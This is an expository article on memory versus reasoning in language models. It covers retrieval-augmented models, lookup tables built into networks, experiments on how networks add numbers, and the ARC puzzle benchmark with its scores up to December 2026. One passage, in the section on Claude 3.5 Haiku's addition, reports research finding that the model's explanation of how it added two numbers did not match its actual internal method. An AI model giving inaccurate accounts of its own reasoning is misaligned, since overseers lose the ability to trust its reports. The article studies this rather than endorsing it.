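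The standard measure of such predictions is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 16 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. On Wikipedia text, the neighbours lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, although the database held only text that the model had already trained on. In another experiment, a model trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59. A model of the same design trained on about three billion tokens reached 15.17, but the first model reached 13.73 when it was given those three billion tokens as a database, without further training.

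Khandelwal and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit without a database. They trained a network until it could predict every token of its training text, which stored the whole text in the weights. The network did badly on new text, with a perplexity of 28.59. Mixing its predictions with the ordinary model's lowered perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 when they used nearest neighbours from the database. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) also reports that an overfitted model adds very little. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that memorising text in the weights damages the network's ability to recognise similar texts, while using a database leaves that ability intact. Counting exact word sequences, which uses no learned similarity, lowered perplexity by only about 0.2.

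In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) found that retrieval improved next-word prediction but not reasoning. They added databases of Wikipedia-style text and of mathematics textbooks to three open models with seven or eight billion weights. Each database lowered perplexity on its own kind of text, and performance on simple tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, often improved slightly. But on a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 14.8% to 13.5% with the textbooks and 12.1% with the general text, and the other two models' scores barely changed.

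Poor retrieval explains part of this. When Geng and colleagues ensured that the correct answer was always among the neighbours, one model's score on multiple-choice science questions rose from 55.8% to 95.6%. But on questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles, its score rose only from 25% to 50%. One question asked for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*, but the neighbours supplied only actors from *Stargate SG-1*.

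Khandelwal's design makes this failure likely, because the retrieved neighbours affect the next-token prediction only after the network has computed its own. If two neighbours each contain half the answer, the network cannot combine them. Retrieval-augmented generation, the more common design today, puts whole retrieved passages into the context, where attention and the later layers can combine them.

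### Lookup tables inside the network

Two studies from 2026 build the lookup into the network. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, starts from the observation that transformers use a lot of computation to recognise fixed phrases. In an example it reproduces from earlier work, the vector at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents a country in the first three layers, then a royal title, and Diana herself only at the sixth layer.

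The Engram module uses a fixed hash function to turn the latest two or three tokens into row numbers, then reads the vectors in those rows of a very large table. This is hard retrieval, since changing one word in a phrase leads to unrelated rows. The network then scores from 0 to 1 how well the retrieved vector fits the wider context and multiplies the vector by that score. This gate can suppress the vector when the phrase means something else in that context or when two phrases happen to share a row.

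Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, a common design in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token. With the total number of weights and the computation per token fixed, performance was best when Engram's table held 20% to 25% of the weights that are inactive on any given token. Larger shares gave worse results, and the researchers conclude that memory cannot replace computation. They then trained two models of 26.7 billion weights on the same text, one with a table and one without.

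| Test | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Factual questions (PopQA) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| Varied hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 58.4% | 60.6% |

The table of phrases helped more on the reasoning tasks than with plain facts, though the opposite might be expected. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the table saving the model work, which leaves more layers for everything else. The vectors at the fifth layer of the Engram model were most like those at about the twelfth layer of the comparison model. If they are right, the table improves reasoning by taking recall out of the layers, where the reasoning itself still happens.

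*Memory Is Not Always Needed* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of memory in two small open models on biology and chemistry questions. In the older model, memory raised accuracy on questions about laboratory protocols from 46% to 53% but lowered accuracy on understanding molecules from 63% to 56%. When questions were grouped by how consistently a model answered them without memory, adding memory raised accuracy by about 2 points in biology and lowered it by about 4 in chemistry. On chemistry questions where the model's reasoning steps had gone wrong without memory, adding it raised accuracy by 4.7 points.

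Bi and colleagues read these results as evidence that a retrieved association can fill a gap in knowledge but can also disrupt sound reasoning. They built a router that uses features of the question to decide whether to consult the memory, in which layers and how strongly. It beat a router that consulted memory equally often but at random, though its advantage over other set-ups was often small. The older model's accuracy at editing molecules was 51% with the router and 48% with extra chemistry training and no memory, and repeated runs varied by about ten points. The evidence for using memory selectively is stronger than the evidence that this router selects well.

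### Examples in the context, rules in the weights

If attention were exemplar recall, transformers should generalise like exemplar models. Dasgupta and colleagues devised a test that can check this, in which colour decides whether an object is a "dax" (green) or a "fep" (purple). Their zero-shot condition trains on a green diamond and a purple diamond, and their partial-exposure condition adds a purple circle. If each mismatch in colour or shape multiplies similarity by 0.2, the context model gives a green circle a 0.83 probability (0.2 / 0.24) of being a "dax" in the zero-shot condition and 0.45 (0.2 / 0.44) in the partial-exposure condition.

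A third condition, cue conflict, controls for a learner's existing bias toward one feature. The learner sees only a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple circle labelled "fep", so colour and shape predict the label equally well. How it then labels a green circle shows which feature it favours when the examples support both equally.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave small transformers two versions of the partial-exposure test. Each object was a list of 64 numbers, with one half standing for colour and the other for shape. In the first version, the names stayed the same throughout training, so the transformer had to learn them in its weights. It then named the missing combination by the predictive half every time, as it would if it followed a rule.

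In the second version, Chan and colleagues first trained the transformer on sequences with randomly reassigned names, so it had to get the names from the examples in its context. Rules and exemplars would have worked equally well in this training. The researchers then put the partial-exposure examples in the context, and the transformer split its answers evenly between the two names, as an exemplar model does.

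The likeness between attention and exemplar models predicts the second result, but two further experiments show that attention does not make it inevitable. When Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences that could be solved only by the rule, it applied the rule to new sequences in its context. They also tested language models trained on ordinary text, using nonsense names and words for colours and shapes. These models favoured colour from the start, so the researchers measured how far partial exposure shifted their answers from those they gave under cue conflict. A model with 70 billion weights shifted clearly towards the predictive feature, whether that was colour or shape. A model with seven billion shifted less, and one with a billion hardly shifted at all.

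All these networks use the same attention formula, so the difference must come from what training does to the weights. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns that only larger models pick up. Making their small transformers larger did not have this effect by itself. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* describes learning from context as the continuous updating of an associative memory. This description fits the small transformers well, but it doesn't explain why a larger model would ignore a feature that its stored examples share with the probe.

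Selective attention could explain this result. An exemplar model that ignores shape and has a mismatch number of 0.02 for colour gives "dax" a probability of 0.98 under zero shot and 0.96 under partial exposure. The test would classify it as a rule follower, even though it compares the probe with every stored example. A transformer's query and key matrices can learn to ignore a feature in the same way. The test therefore measures how many features a system uses, but can't show whether the system retrieves cases.

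The finding about weights is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. The networks that Dasgupta and colleagues trained could use only their weights, yet they behaved largely like exemplar models, the larger ones more so. GPT-J also relied only on its weights when it formed nouns from invented adjectives, and its choices were influenced by how often similar words appeared in its training data. In the task Chan's transformers learned, one half of each object perfectly predicted its name. English suffixes are much less regular, so a network that has learned thousands of half-regular patterns may have no single reliable feature to use.

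## How language models add two numbers

Addition has an agreed rule, so it is useful for distinguishing recall from procedure. A language model that relies on similar cases should fail on sums far from those it trained on. People learning alphabet arithmetic start with a procedure and come to rely on recall, while some neural networks memorize examples first and learn a procedure later.

### A square of missing sums

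In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained the already trained model further on one task, to add two numbers from 0 to 99. A copy trained on a random 70% of the 10,000 possible sums got all the others right. They then trained another copy on every sum except the 441 in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. In a table with one number along each side, the missing sums form a square.

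This second copy trained on more than 95% of the sums, and every number from 0 to 99 appeared in its training. But it failed in the middle of the square and succeeded only near the edges, where it had trained on nearby sums. When the square was 10 numbers wide instead of 20, accuracy was 100%. Wider squares made accuracy worse. The same failure appeared when the researchers moved the square, used numbers up to 499 with a proportionally larger square, or repeated some sums to make up for the missing numbers.

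Like the partial-exposure test, this experiment keeps the question fixed and changes the training cases around it. Hu and colleagues use "case-based" only for the behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 looks up stored sums. A system that averaged the numerical answers to neighbouring sums would do well in the square. For example, 39 + 50 and 61 + 50 come to 89 and 111, whose average is the right answer to 50 + 50. But a language model chooses among symbols, and 89, 100 and 111 are just different symbols to GPT-2, so most of a sum's neighbours point to wrong answers.

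Larger models gave less clear results. Llama 2, a 2023 model with seven billion weights, learned sums in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. A copy that started with random weights got 30% of the withheld square right, compared with 92% of the test sums when the split was random. A copy that had already trained on ordinary text showed no hole, but the hole came back when the researchers wrote the same sums with the letters A to I in place of the digits. GPT-3.5, a stronger model from the same period, showed almost no hole in base 9. It got 97.5% of a withheld square right, compared with 99.98% of the test sums with a random split.

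The result with letters suggests that Llama 2 had learned something about digits from training on text, rather than a general skill of working out rules. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites similar failures in other models that were good at ordinary addition. Some did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, and some gave different answers to A + B and B + A.

### Written steps and explicit rules

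People add large numbers by writing down intermediate results, so Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out each column before giving its answer. This helped with large squares, but the model still failed on sums such as 47 + 48. The units column gives 7 + 8 = 15, so the 1 is carried and the tens column becomes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. Every sum with a 4 in both tens places was in the withheld square. The model had often added 4 and 4 in the units column, which was enough for 42 + 43. But nothing is carried into the units column, so no training sum contained the step 4 + 4 + 1.

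Hu and colleagues conclude that the model was still reciting cases, only smaller ones. This is debatable under their own definition. They accept that rule-based reasoning needs some memorised facts, provided there are finitely many and a reasonable training set can cover them. Column addition needs only 200 steps, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. A model that recalls these steps in the right order is very close to following a rule, and withholding the square had removed some of the steps it needed.

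Rule-following fine-tuning teaches the model the rule directly. Each question comes with a short program for column addition, and the model learns to quote each line of the program before applying it and to write down the new value of every variable. After training on 100 examples with one to five digits, GPT-3.5 got more than 95% of twelve-digit sums right. Its accuracy was over 40 percentage points lower when it was trained on written steps without the rule. Llama 2 needed about 150,000 examples and got 91% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% when trained on written steps alone.

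Quoting the rule at each step mattered more than including the program in the question, and removing the program lowered accuracy only slightly. Most of the remaining errors were copying mistakes. The model always chose the right line of the program, but when it had to remove the last digit from a list of seven, it sometimes removed two. The 100 examples probably taught GPT-3.5 how to use abilities it already had rather than how to add, since it got 46% of 15-digit sums right when it answered directly.

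### Adding on a circle

In much smaller networks, researchers have found a complete procedure for a related task, modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol that did not indicate its size.

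The network learned to place the numbers around a circle. It turns a number $a$ into the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. Its number table supplies the sine and cosine of the two angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, and the layers after it combine them with a school formula:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

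A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which equals 1 when $c$ is correct and is smaller otherwise. The network doesn't have to compute the remainder separately, because sums past 112 continue round the circle.

One circle is not enough to pick out the right answer, because some wrong answers land very close to it. The network Nanda and colleagues studied uses five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. For 100 + 20, the right answer is 120 – 113 = 7. The table compares 7 with 15, giving each circle the same weight.

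| $k$ | Score of 7 (correct) | Score of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | –0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | –0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

The two answers are barely distinguishable using the first circle alone, but the total separates them. To check that the network worked this way, the researchers removed parts of its final output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while keeping only those five improved them.

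The network did not start with this method. It soon got every training pair right but almost no new ones, and stayed that way for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). At around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. This late, sudden generalisation is called grokking, and researchers first reported it in 2022.

The change inside the network was more gradual than the jump in its accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found that it memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs, then gradually built the circular method between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 without improving on new pairs. In the last phase, up to epoch 14,000, it removed what it had memorised, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. Weight decay, a form of regularization that keeps shrinking the weights, drove this change because memorising the pairs takes larger weights than the circular method does.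 Without weight decay or some other regularization, the networks did not grok.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a related network, trained on modular multiplication, converts multiplication into addition. For remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 and 6 are the second and third powers of 3, so their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Researchers had missed this because they were using a mathematical tool suited to addition, which made the network's method look like an untidy mixture of every frequency. A network can therefore contain an orderly procedure that researchers miss because they analyse it in the wrong terms.

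Hu and colleagues asked whether grokking also depends on which cases are present. They trained five small transformers on remainders after division by 59, with the settings of an earlier grokking study. When trained on a random 80% of the pairs, such a network gets all the remaining pairs right. For this test, they instead withheld a square 16 numbers wide. Although this left more pairs for training (92%), holes appeared in the square in all five networks. A network that had fully learned the circular method should have had none, since the method treats every pair alike. The researchers measured only accuracy, so they could not tell whether the networks had learned a distorted version of the method or something else.

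Networks can learn ordinary addition as a procedure too. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes a small transformer that became accurate at five-digit sums and explains the algorithm it learned. A larger network that started with a copy of the small transformer's weights and was trained mostly on subtraction reused the addition machinery for both operations.

### A bag of heuristics

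General language models learn from text in which sums are only a small part, and they seem to add in a messier way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-J (2021), Pythia (2023) and two sizes of Llama 3 (2024). They used short problems such as 226 – 68, in which each number and the answer is a single token. To find which components mattered, they replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed.

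A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operation to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 units in each of these layers, some 1.5% of the layer, were enough to produce it. Most of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one unit in Llama 3 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even.

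No single unit determines the answer, but the sets of answers they promote overlap. Suppose the problem is 226 – 68. One unit might promote answers from 150 to 180, another answers that end in 8, and a third answers from 140 to 165. Only 158, the correct answer, gets support from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the units contribute independently and in no particular order.

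To test the idea, they switched off all the units of one type. This lowered accuracy on the problems that fit that type's pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Switching off the units that fit a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other units. The models made mistakes because the matching units gave the right answer too little support, not because too few units matched.

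This resembles soft retrieval, except that the model stores patterns instead of cases. Because one pattern covers thousands of problems, the model can answer many it has not seen in training. The way this method develops also differs from grokking. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia through training and found that the heuristics built up gradually from the first checkpoint at which it could do arithmetic. They saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method or that another method was replacing them.

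Other work finds more order in how language models add. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of units for separate digit positions in a wide range of models, and describes the result as a structured process. In Goodfire's *A geometric calculator*, a language model adds on several circles at once. For 6 + 8, the numbers fall at positions 1 and 3 on a circle of period 5, which add to 4. On a circle of period 10, the sum wraps around and also lands at 4. Further circles help narrow the answer to 14. The researchers moved the model's activity along all the circles together to show that the circles affect the answer. Some of the heuristics may be parts of this method seen one unit at a time, since a unit that responds to even numbers tracks position on a circle of period 2.

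### Two paths to 95

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Modular Arithmetic* summarises their finding as two pathways, one for the rough size of the result and one for its last digit. The first gives a value near 92. The second works like a small lookup table. According to a review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one feature responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The correct answer, 95, is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

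The method works whenever the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, so neither path has to find the exact sum alone. The last-digit table needs only 100 entries and applies to any two numbers, including ones the model has never added. But the estimate gets harder as the numbers grow. For a 20-digit sum, an error of less than 5 requires getting nearly every digit right, so this shortcut can't replace carrying.

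The model's explanation of its answer did not match the trace. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that when asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, while its own method of calculating developed separately.

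### Long sums in newer models

Larger models still make mistakes when adding long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Google researchers Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer. The test had 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that did not run code scored well below 100% on long sums, although models of that generation had won medals at mathematics competitions.

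Most of the mistakes were misalignment errors or close carry errors. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as though one of them were shifted by a few places. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Together these accounted for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's.

Close carry errors seemed to occur almost independently. If a model gets each close carry wrong 2% of the time, it gets a sum with 15 of them right about 74% of the time. Some of the misalignment comes from how models read numbers. GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, and it was more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three. These mistakes look more like unreliable column addition than a search for similar sums. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, since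 it usually wrote a short program. Its remaining errors came from not using the program or from miscopying the result.

A model that is given the rule for addition may not apply it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, gave models a rule that adds one column of digits, then applies itself to the remaining columns. Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, fell from 82% to 0%.

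Barman and colleagues take such falls in accuracy as evidence that the models have not mastered the rule. But a constant error rate per step would explain much of Qwen3-32B's decline. The longer sums need seven times as many steps, so 90% accuracy on the shorter sums would fall to about 48% (0.9⁷), not far above the 39% they observed. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama, so its collapse needs another explanation. Their stronger evidence is the models' written steps. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct sequence of steps for only 24 of the 90 five-digit sums it got right, so it must have reached most of its answers some other way.

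In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a person who has never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else. All her past sums fit both meanings, so they can't show that 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5. A model's correct answers on any finite test also fit both addition and countless other functions. Because the problem applies to people too, it gives no reason to think that people follow rules and models don't. It does explain why accuracy alone can't settle what a model has learned, even on problems from a range withheld from training, and why researchers also examine the model's steps and weights.

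### The same procedure in another form

Llama 2's failure with letters in place of digits has a parallel outside arithmetic. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues studied planning problems in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). Suppose a cook must boil water for 10 minutes and chop vegetables for 15, can do both at once, and then needs 20 minutes to finish the dish. The shortest total time is 35 minutes. The general method is to find the chain of dependent steps that takes the longest.

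The researchers wrote the same problems as ordinary text, lists of connections and computer code. They trained small models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Olmo 2 families, each model on one form, and tested them on all three. Models trained on lists or code usually became good at that form but did not reliably improve on text. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, trained only on lists, added up all the times in the text problems, which would give 45 minutes for the cook.

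The order of training made a large difference. When the same model trained on lists first and then on text, it got 78% of the text problems right, equal to GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024 that had no special training. The same amount of training on text alone gave 70%, and training on text first and then lists gave 43%. The model trained on lists first compared several chains of steps, while the model trained only on text often followed just one.

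Lin and colleagues also asked whether success depended more on having learned many fairly similar problems or a few very similar ones. They measured similarity mainly by which steps depended on which, ignoring the wording. For the model trained on text alone, accuracy on text problems correlated at 0.24 with similarity to the closest learned problems and at 0.18 with the number of similar ones. After the better sequence, the figures were 0.27 and 0.25. These correlations are weak and the second gap is tiny, but similarity to the closest problems predicted success slightly better in every comparison the researchers could make. A model can benefit from a problem with the same structure only if it can find that structure in the text, and the model trained only on lists could not.

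## ARC puzzles, built so that remembered answers do not help

Critics of memory-based accounts can accept all that retrieval does well and still object that intelligence is shown in cases unlike any in memory. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, based a test on this objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a high score on a single task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a program's skill by giving it more training data. One of his examples, OpenAI Five, learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. It beat the reigning world champions, but within days of its public release some ordinary players had found strategies that reliably defeated it.

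Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. Without the weights he gives to different tasks, his formula is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \theta\,\frac{GD}{P+E}$$

Here $\theta$ is the level of skill the system reaches, $P$ is how much of the solution its designers built in, and $E$ is how much of it the system gained from experience. The generalization difficulty, $GD$, is the share of the solution that the system's experience did not cover. A table of every question on a test and its answer has a $GD$ of zero, so its intelligence is zero however well it scores. Chollet defined these quantities using the length of the shortest computer program that solves a task. No method can calculate that length in general, so researchers can use the formula to guide the design of a test but not to calculate scores.

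### A small puzzle

Chollet published a set of puzzles with the paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Here is a much smaller invented example, in which 0 stands for black, 2 for red, 3 for green, 4 for yellow and 5 for grey:

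```
First pair            Second pair           New grid

2 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    4 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    3 0 0 0
0 5 5 0    0 2 2 0    0 0 5 0    0 0 4 0    0 0 0 0
0 5 0 0    0 2 0 0    0 5 5 5    0 4 4 4    5 5 0 0
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    5 5 0 0
```

The grey shape takes the colour of the corner cell, and the corner cell turns black, so the answer is a green square at the bottom left. Hard retrieval copies the output of the nearest example and gives a red L-shape instead. The new grid differs from the first input in 6 of its 16 cells and from the second in 7, so the first example is the nearest. Letting both examples vote on each cell also fails, because green appears in neither output.

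A defender of memory could answer that people do remember useful relations, such as one object taking its colour from another. Chollet allowed for such knowledge by limiting the puzzles to a few basic concepts, such as objects, symmetry and counting, which he expected every solver to have. But a person who knows hundreds of these relations still has to pick one and check it against the examples, and the averaging formula includes neither step.

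### Approximate retrieval

In a 2023 essay, *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet described a language model as a database of programs stored as vectors. A request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare retrieves a program for changing style, with the poem and the author as its inputs. The model can also interpolate between neighbouring programs to produce ones that never occurred in its training text. This makes it more capable than a store of facts, but in Chollet's view it still fails when a task needs a program far from any it has stored.

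Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a similar criticism that year, calling what language models do "approximate retrieval". A database returns the exact record a user asks for, while a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word. Kambhampati argued that people mistake the result for reasoning because they cannot tell which problems closely resemble ones in the training text.

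His group tested this with Blocksworld, an old planning problem in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. They made a disguised version by changing only the words, so that picking up a block became "attack" and stacking it became "overcome". A conventional planning program solves both versions equally well. In 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that the best ordinary language model solved about 63% of the plain problems, and that none solved even 5% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, solved 98% of the plain problems and 53% of the disguised ones, so it still depended on familiar words, though much less than the ordinary models did.

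*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to 11 familiar tasks. One was addition in base 9, where 45 + 37 is 83, because 5 + 7 makes one nine and three units. Another was judging whether a chess opening is legal when the knights and bishops have swapped starting places. The researchers added simple questions to check that a model understood the changed conditions. GPT-4 and the other models of the time did consistently worse on the altered tasks, though usually better than chance. Neither reciting alone nor a general procedure would explain both results.

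*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper from Apple, extended this to school mathematics by changing the names and numbers in known problems and sometimes adding an irrelevant remark. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. When the problem also mentioned that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, some models subtracted five. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and their failures are now in the past. The method is still useful because, like withholding squares in studies of addition, it changes how close a problem is to familiar cases without changing its logic.

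### The scores from 2020 to 2026

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024 to run contests on the puzzles. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes three versions of the benchmark. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but requires longer chains of steps. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games.

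Contest entries run without internet access on limited hardware, while companies run their models on their own servers, so their scores are not directly comparable. The table's figures up to September 2026 come from ARC Prize's own reports, and those for December 2026 come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the contest results.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
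| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o, without long reasoning | about 5% |
| | December 2024 | Contest winner | 53.5% |
| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3 | under 3% |
| | December 2025 | Contest winner | 24.0% |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added refinement | 54% |
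| | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with its earlier reasoning kept |
| | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with its earlier reasoning kept |
| | December 2026 | Contest winner | 72.56% |

ARC Prize (2024) reported a best contest score of 55.5% that year. The team that achieved it did not publish its code, so the prize went to the team with 53.5%. In 2026, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the contest's Grand Prize threshold, which nobody had reached in the previous two years.

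These scores show that learning machines can solve the puzzles. Whether they also show that such machines do more than retrieve from memory depends on how the systems solved the puzzles.

### Search and checking

The 2020 winner used brute-force search. It tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one turned every example input into the right output. In the invented puzzle, the program "turn grey cells red and the corner cell black" fits the first pair but not the second, so the search rejects it. This is explicit inference, because the check works the same way on any puzzle, whether or not it resembles an earlier one. The drawback is the number of candidates. A library of 100 operations gives a million programs three steps long and ten billion programs five steps long.

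A language model can shorten the search by proposing likely programs. ARC Prize (2025) called its review of that year's contest "Year of the Refinement Loop", after systems that generate candidates, test them on the examples and revise them. Jeremy Berman's system evolved solutions written in English, and Eric Pang's evolved Python programs and saved useful pieces for later puzzles. A refinement loop by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31. The model's weights stayed the same, so the gain came from how the loop used the model's proposals.

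Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that solves some ARC puzzles without a neural network. It uses an evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers, to find the rule that best compresses the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing for each. Combined with the winning neural system of 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, against 24% for the neural system alone. The two methods evidently solve some different puzzles, so one is probably not just a slower way of doing the other.

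### Learning during the test

The contest winners of 2024 and 2025 both adjusted their networks' weights while taking the test. With the invented puzzle, such a system can train on one pair and try to predict the other. It can also make more examples by rotating the grids and swapping the colours, since the rule still holds after both changes. After this brief training, the network answers the new grid.

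This fits neither side of the argument neatly. The network stores the examples in its weights, as in McClelland and Rumelhart's model, but the aim is to find a function that covers all of them, and training corrects a function that fails on any pair. The extreme case is CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu. It starts with only 76,000 random weights and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Its answers cannot be recollections of other puzzles, because it trains on no others. Its design does build in some knowledge, such as treating rotated and recoloured grids alike, which counts towards $P$ in Chollet's formula.

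Slightly larger networks do better when they can learn from many puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, using the example pairs from both the training puzzles and the puzzles it had to solve. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million weights and revises its answer up to 16 times, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Both did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, scoring 7% and 8%.

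### Training on generated puzzles

Training on generated puzzles is the method that looks most like better retrieval. The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA, trained a four-billion-weight model on artificial puzzles before the test. The Foundation describes how a company could do this on a huge scale. The company would have a model invent puzzles and solve them, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the model on the reasoning behind them. After millions of rounds, most hidden puzzles would closely resemble a training puzzle, and the model would hardly need to adapt. This "buys" skill in Chollet's sense, because it raises experience ($E$) and lowers generalization difficulty ($GD$).

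The Foundation believes that this has happened with the leading models, deliberately or by accident. Its evidence is a trace from Gemini 3 Deep Think, which described the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The trace is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but it doesn't show how much that material helped, and the Foundation has acknowledged that it does not know. The puzzles used to test companies' models have also passed through those companies' servers and could have leaked, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

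### Long written reasoning

The sharpest jump in ARC-AGI-1 scores came from models that write long reasoning before they answer. The Foundation says language models without this step are limited to "memorization and interpolative retrieval", and reports that even the newest of these models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Chollet suggested in 2024 that o3 searches over programs written in ordinary language. The amount of searching varies widely. Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the slower Deep Think version used 138,000 to solve it.

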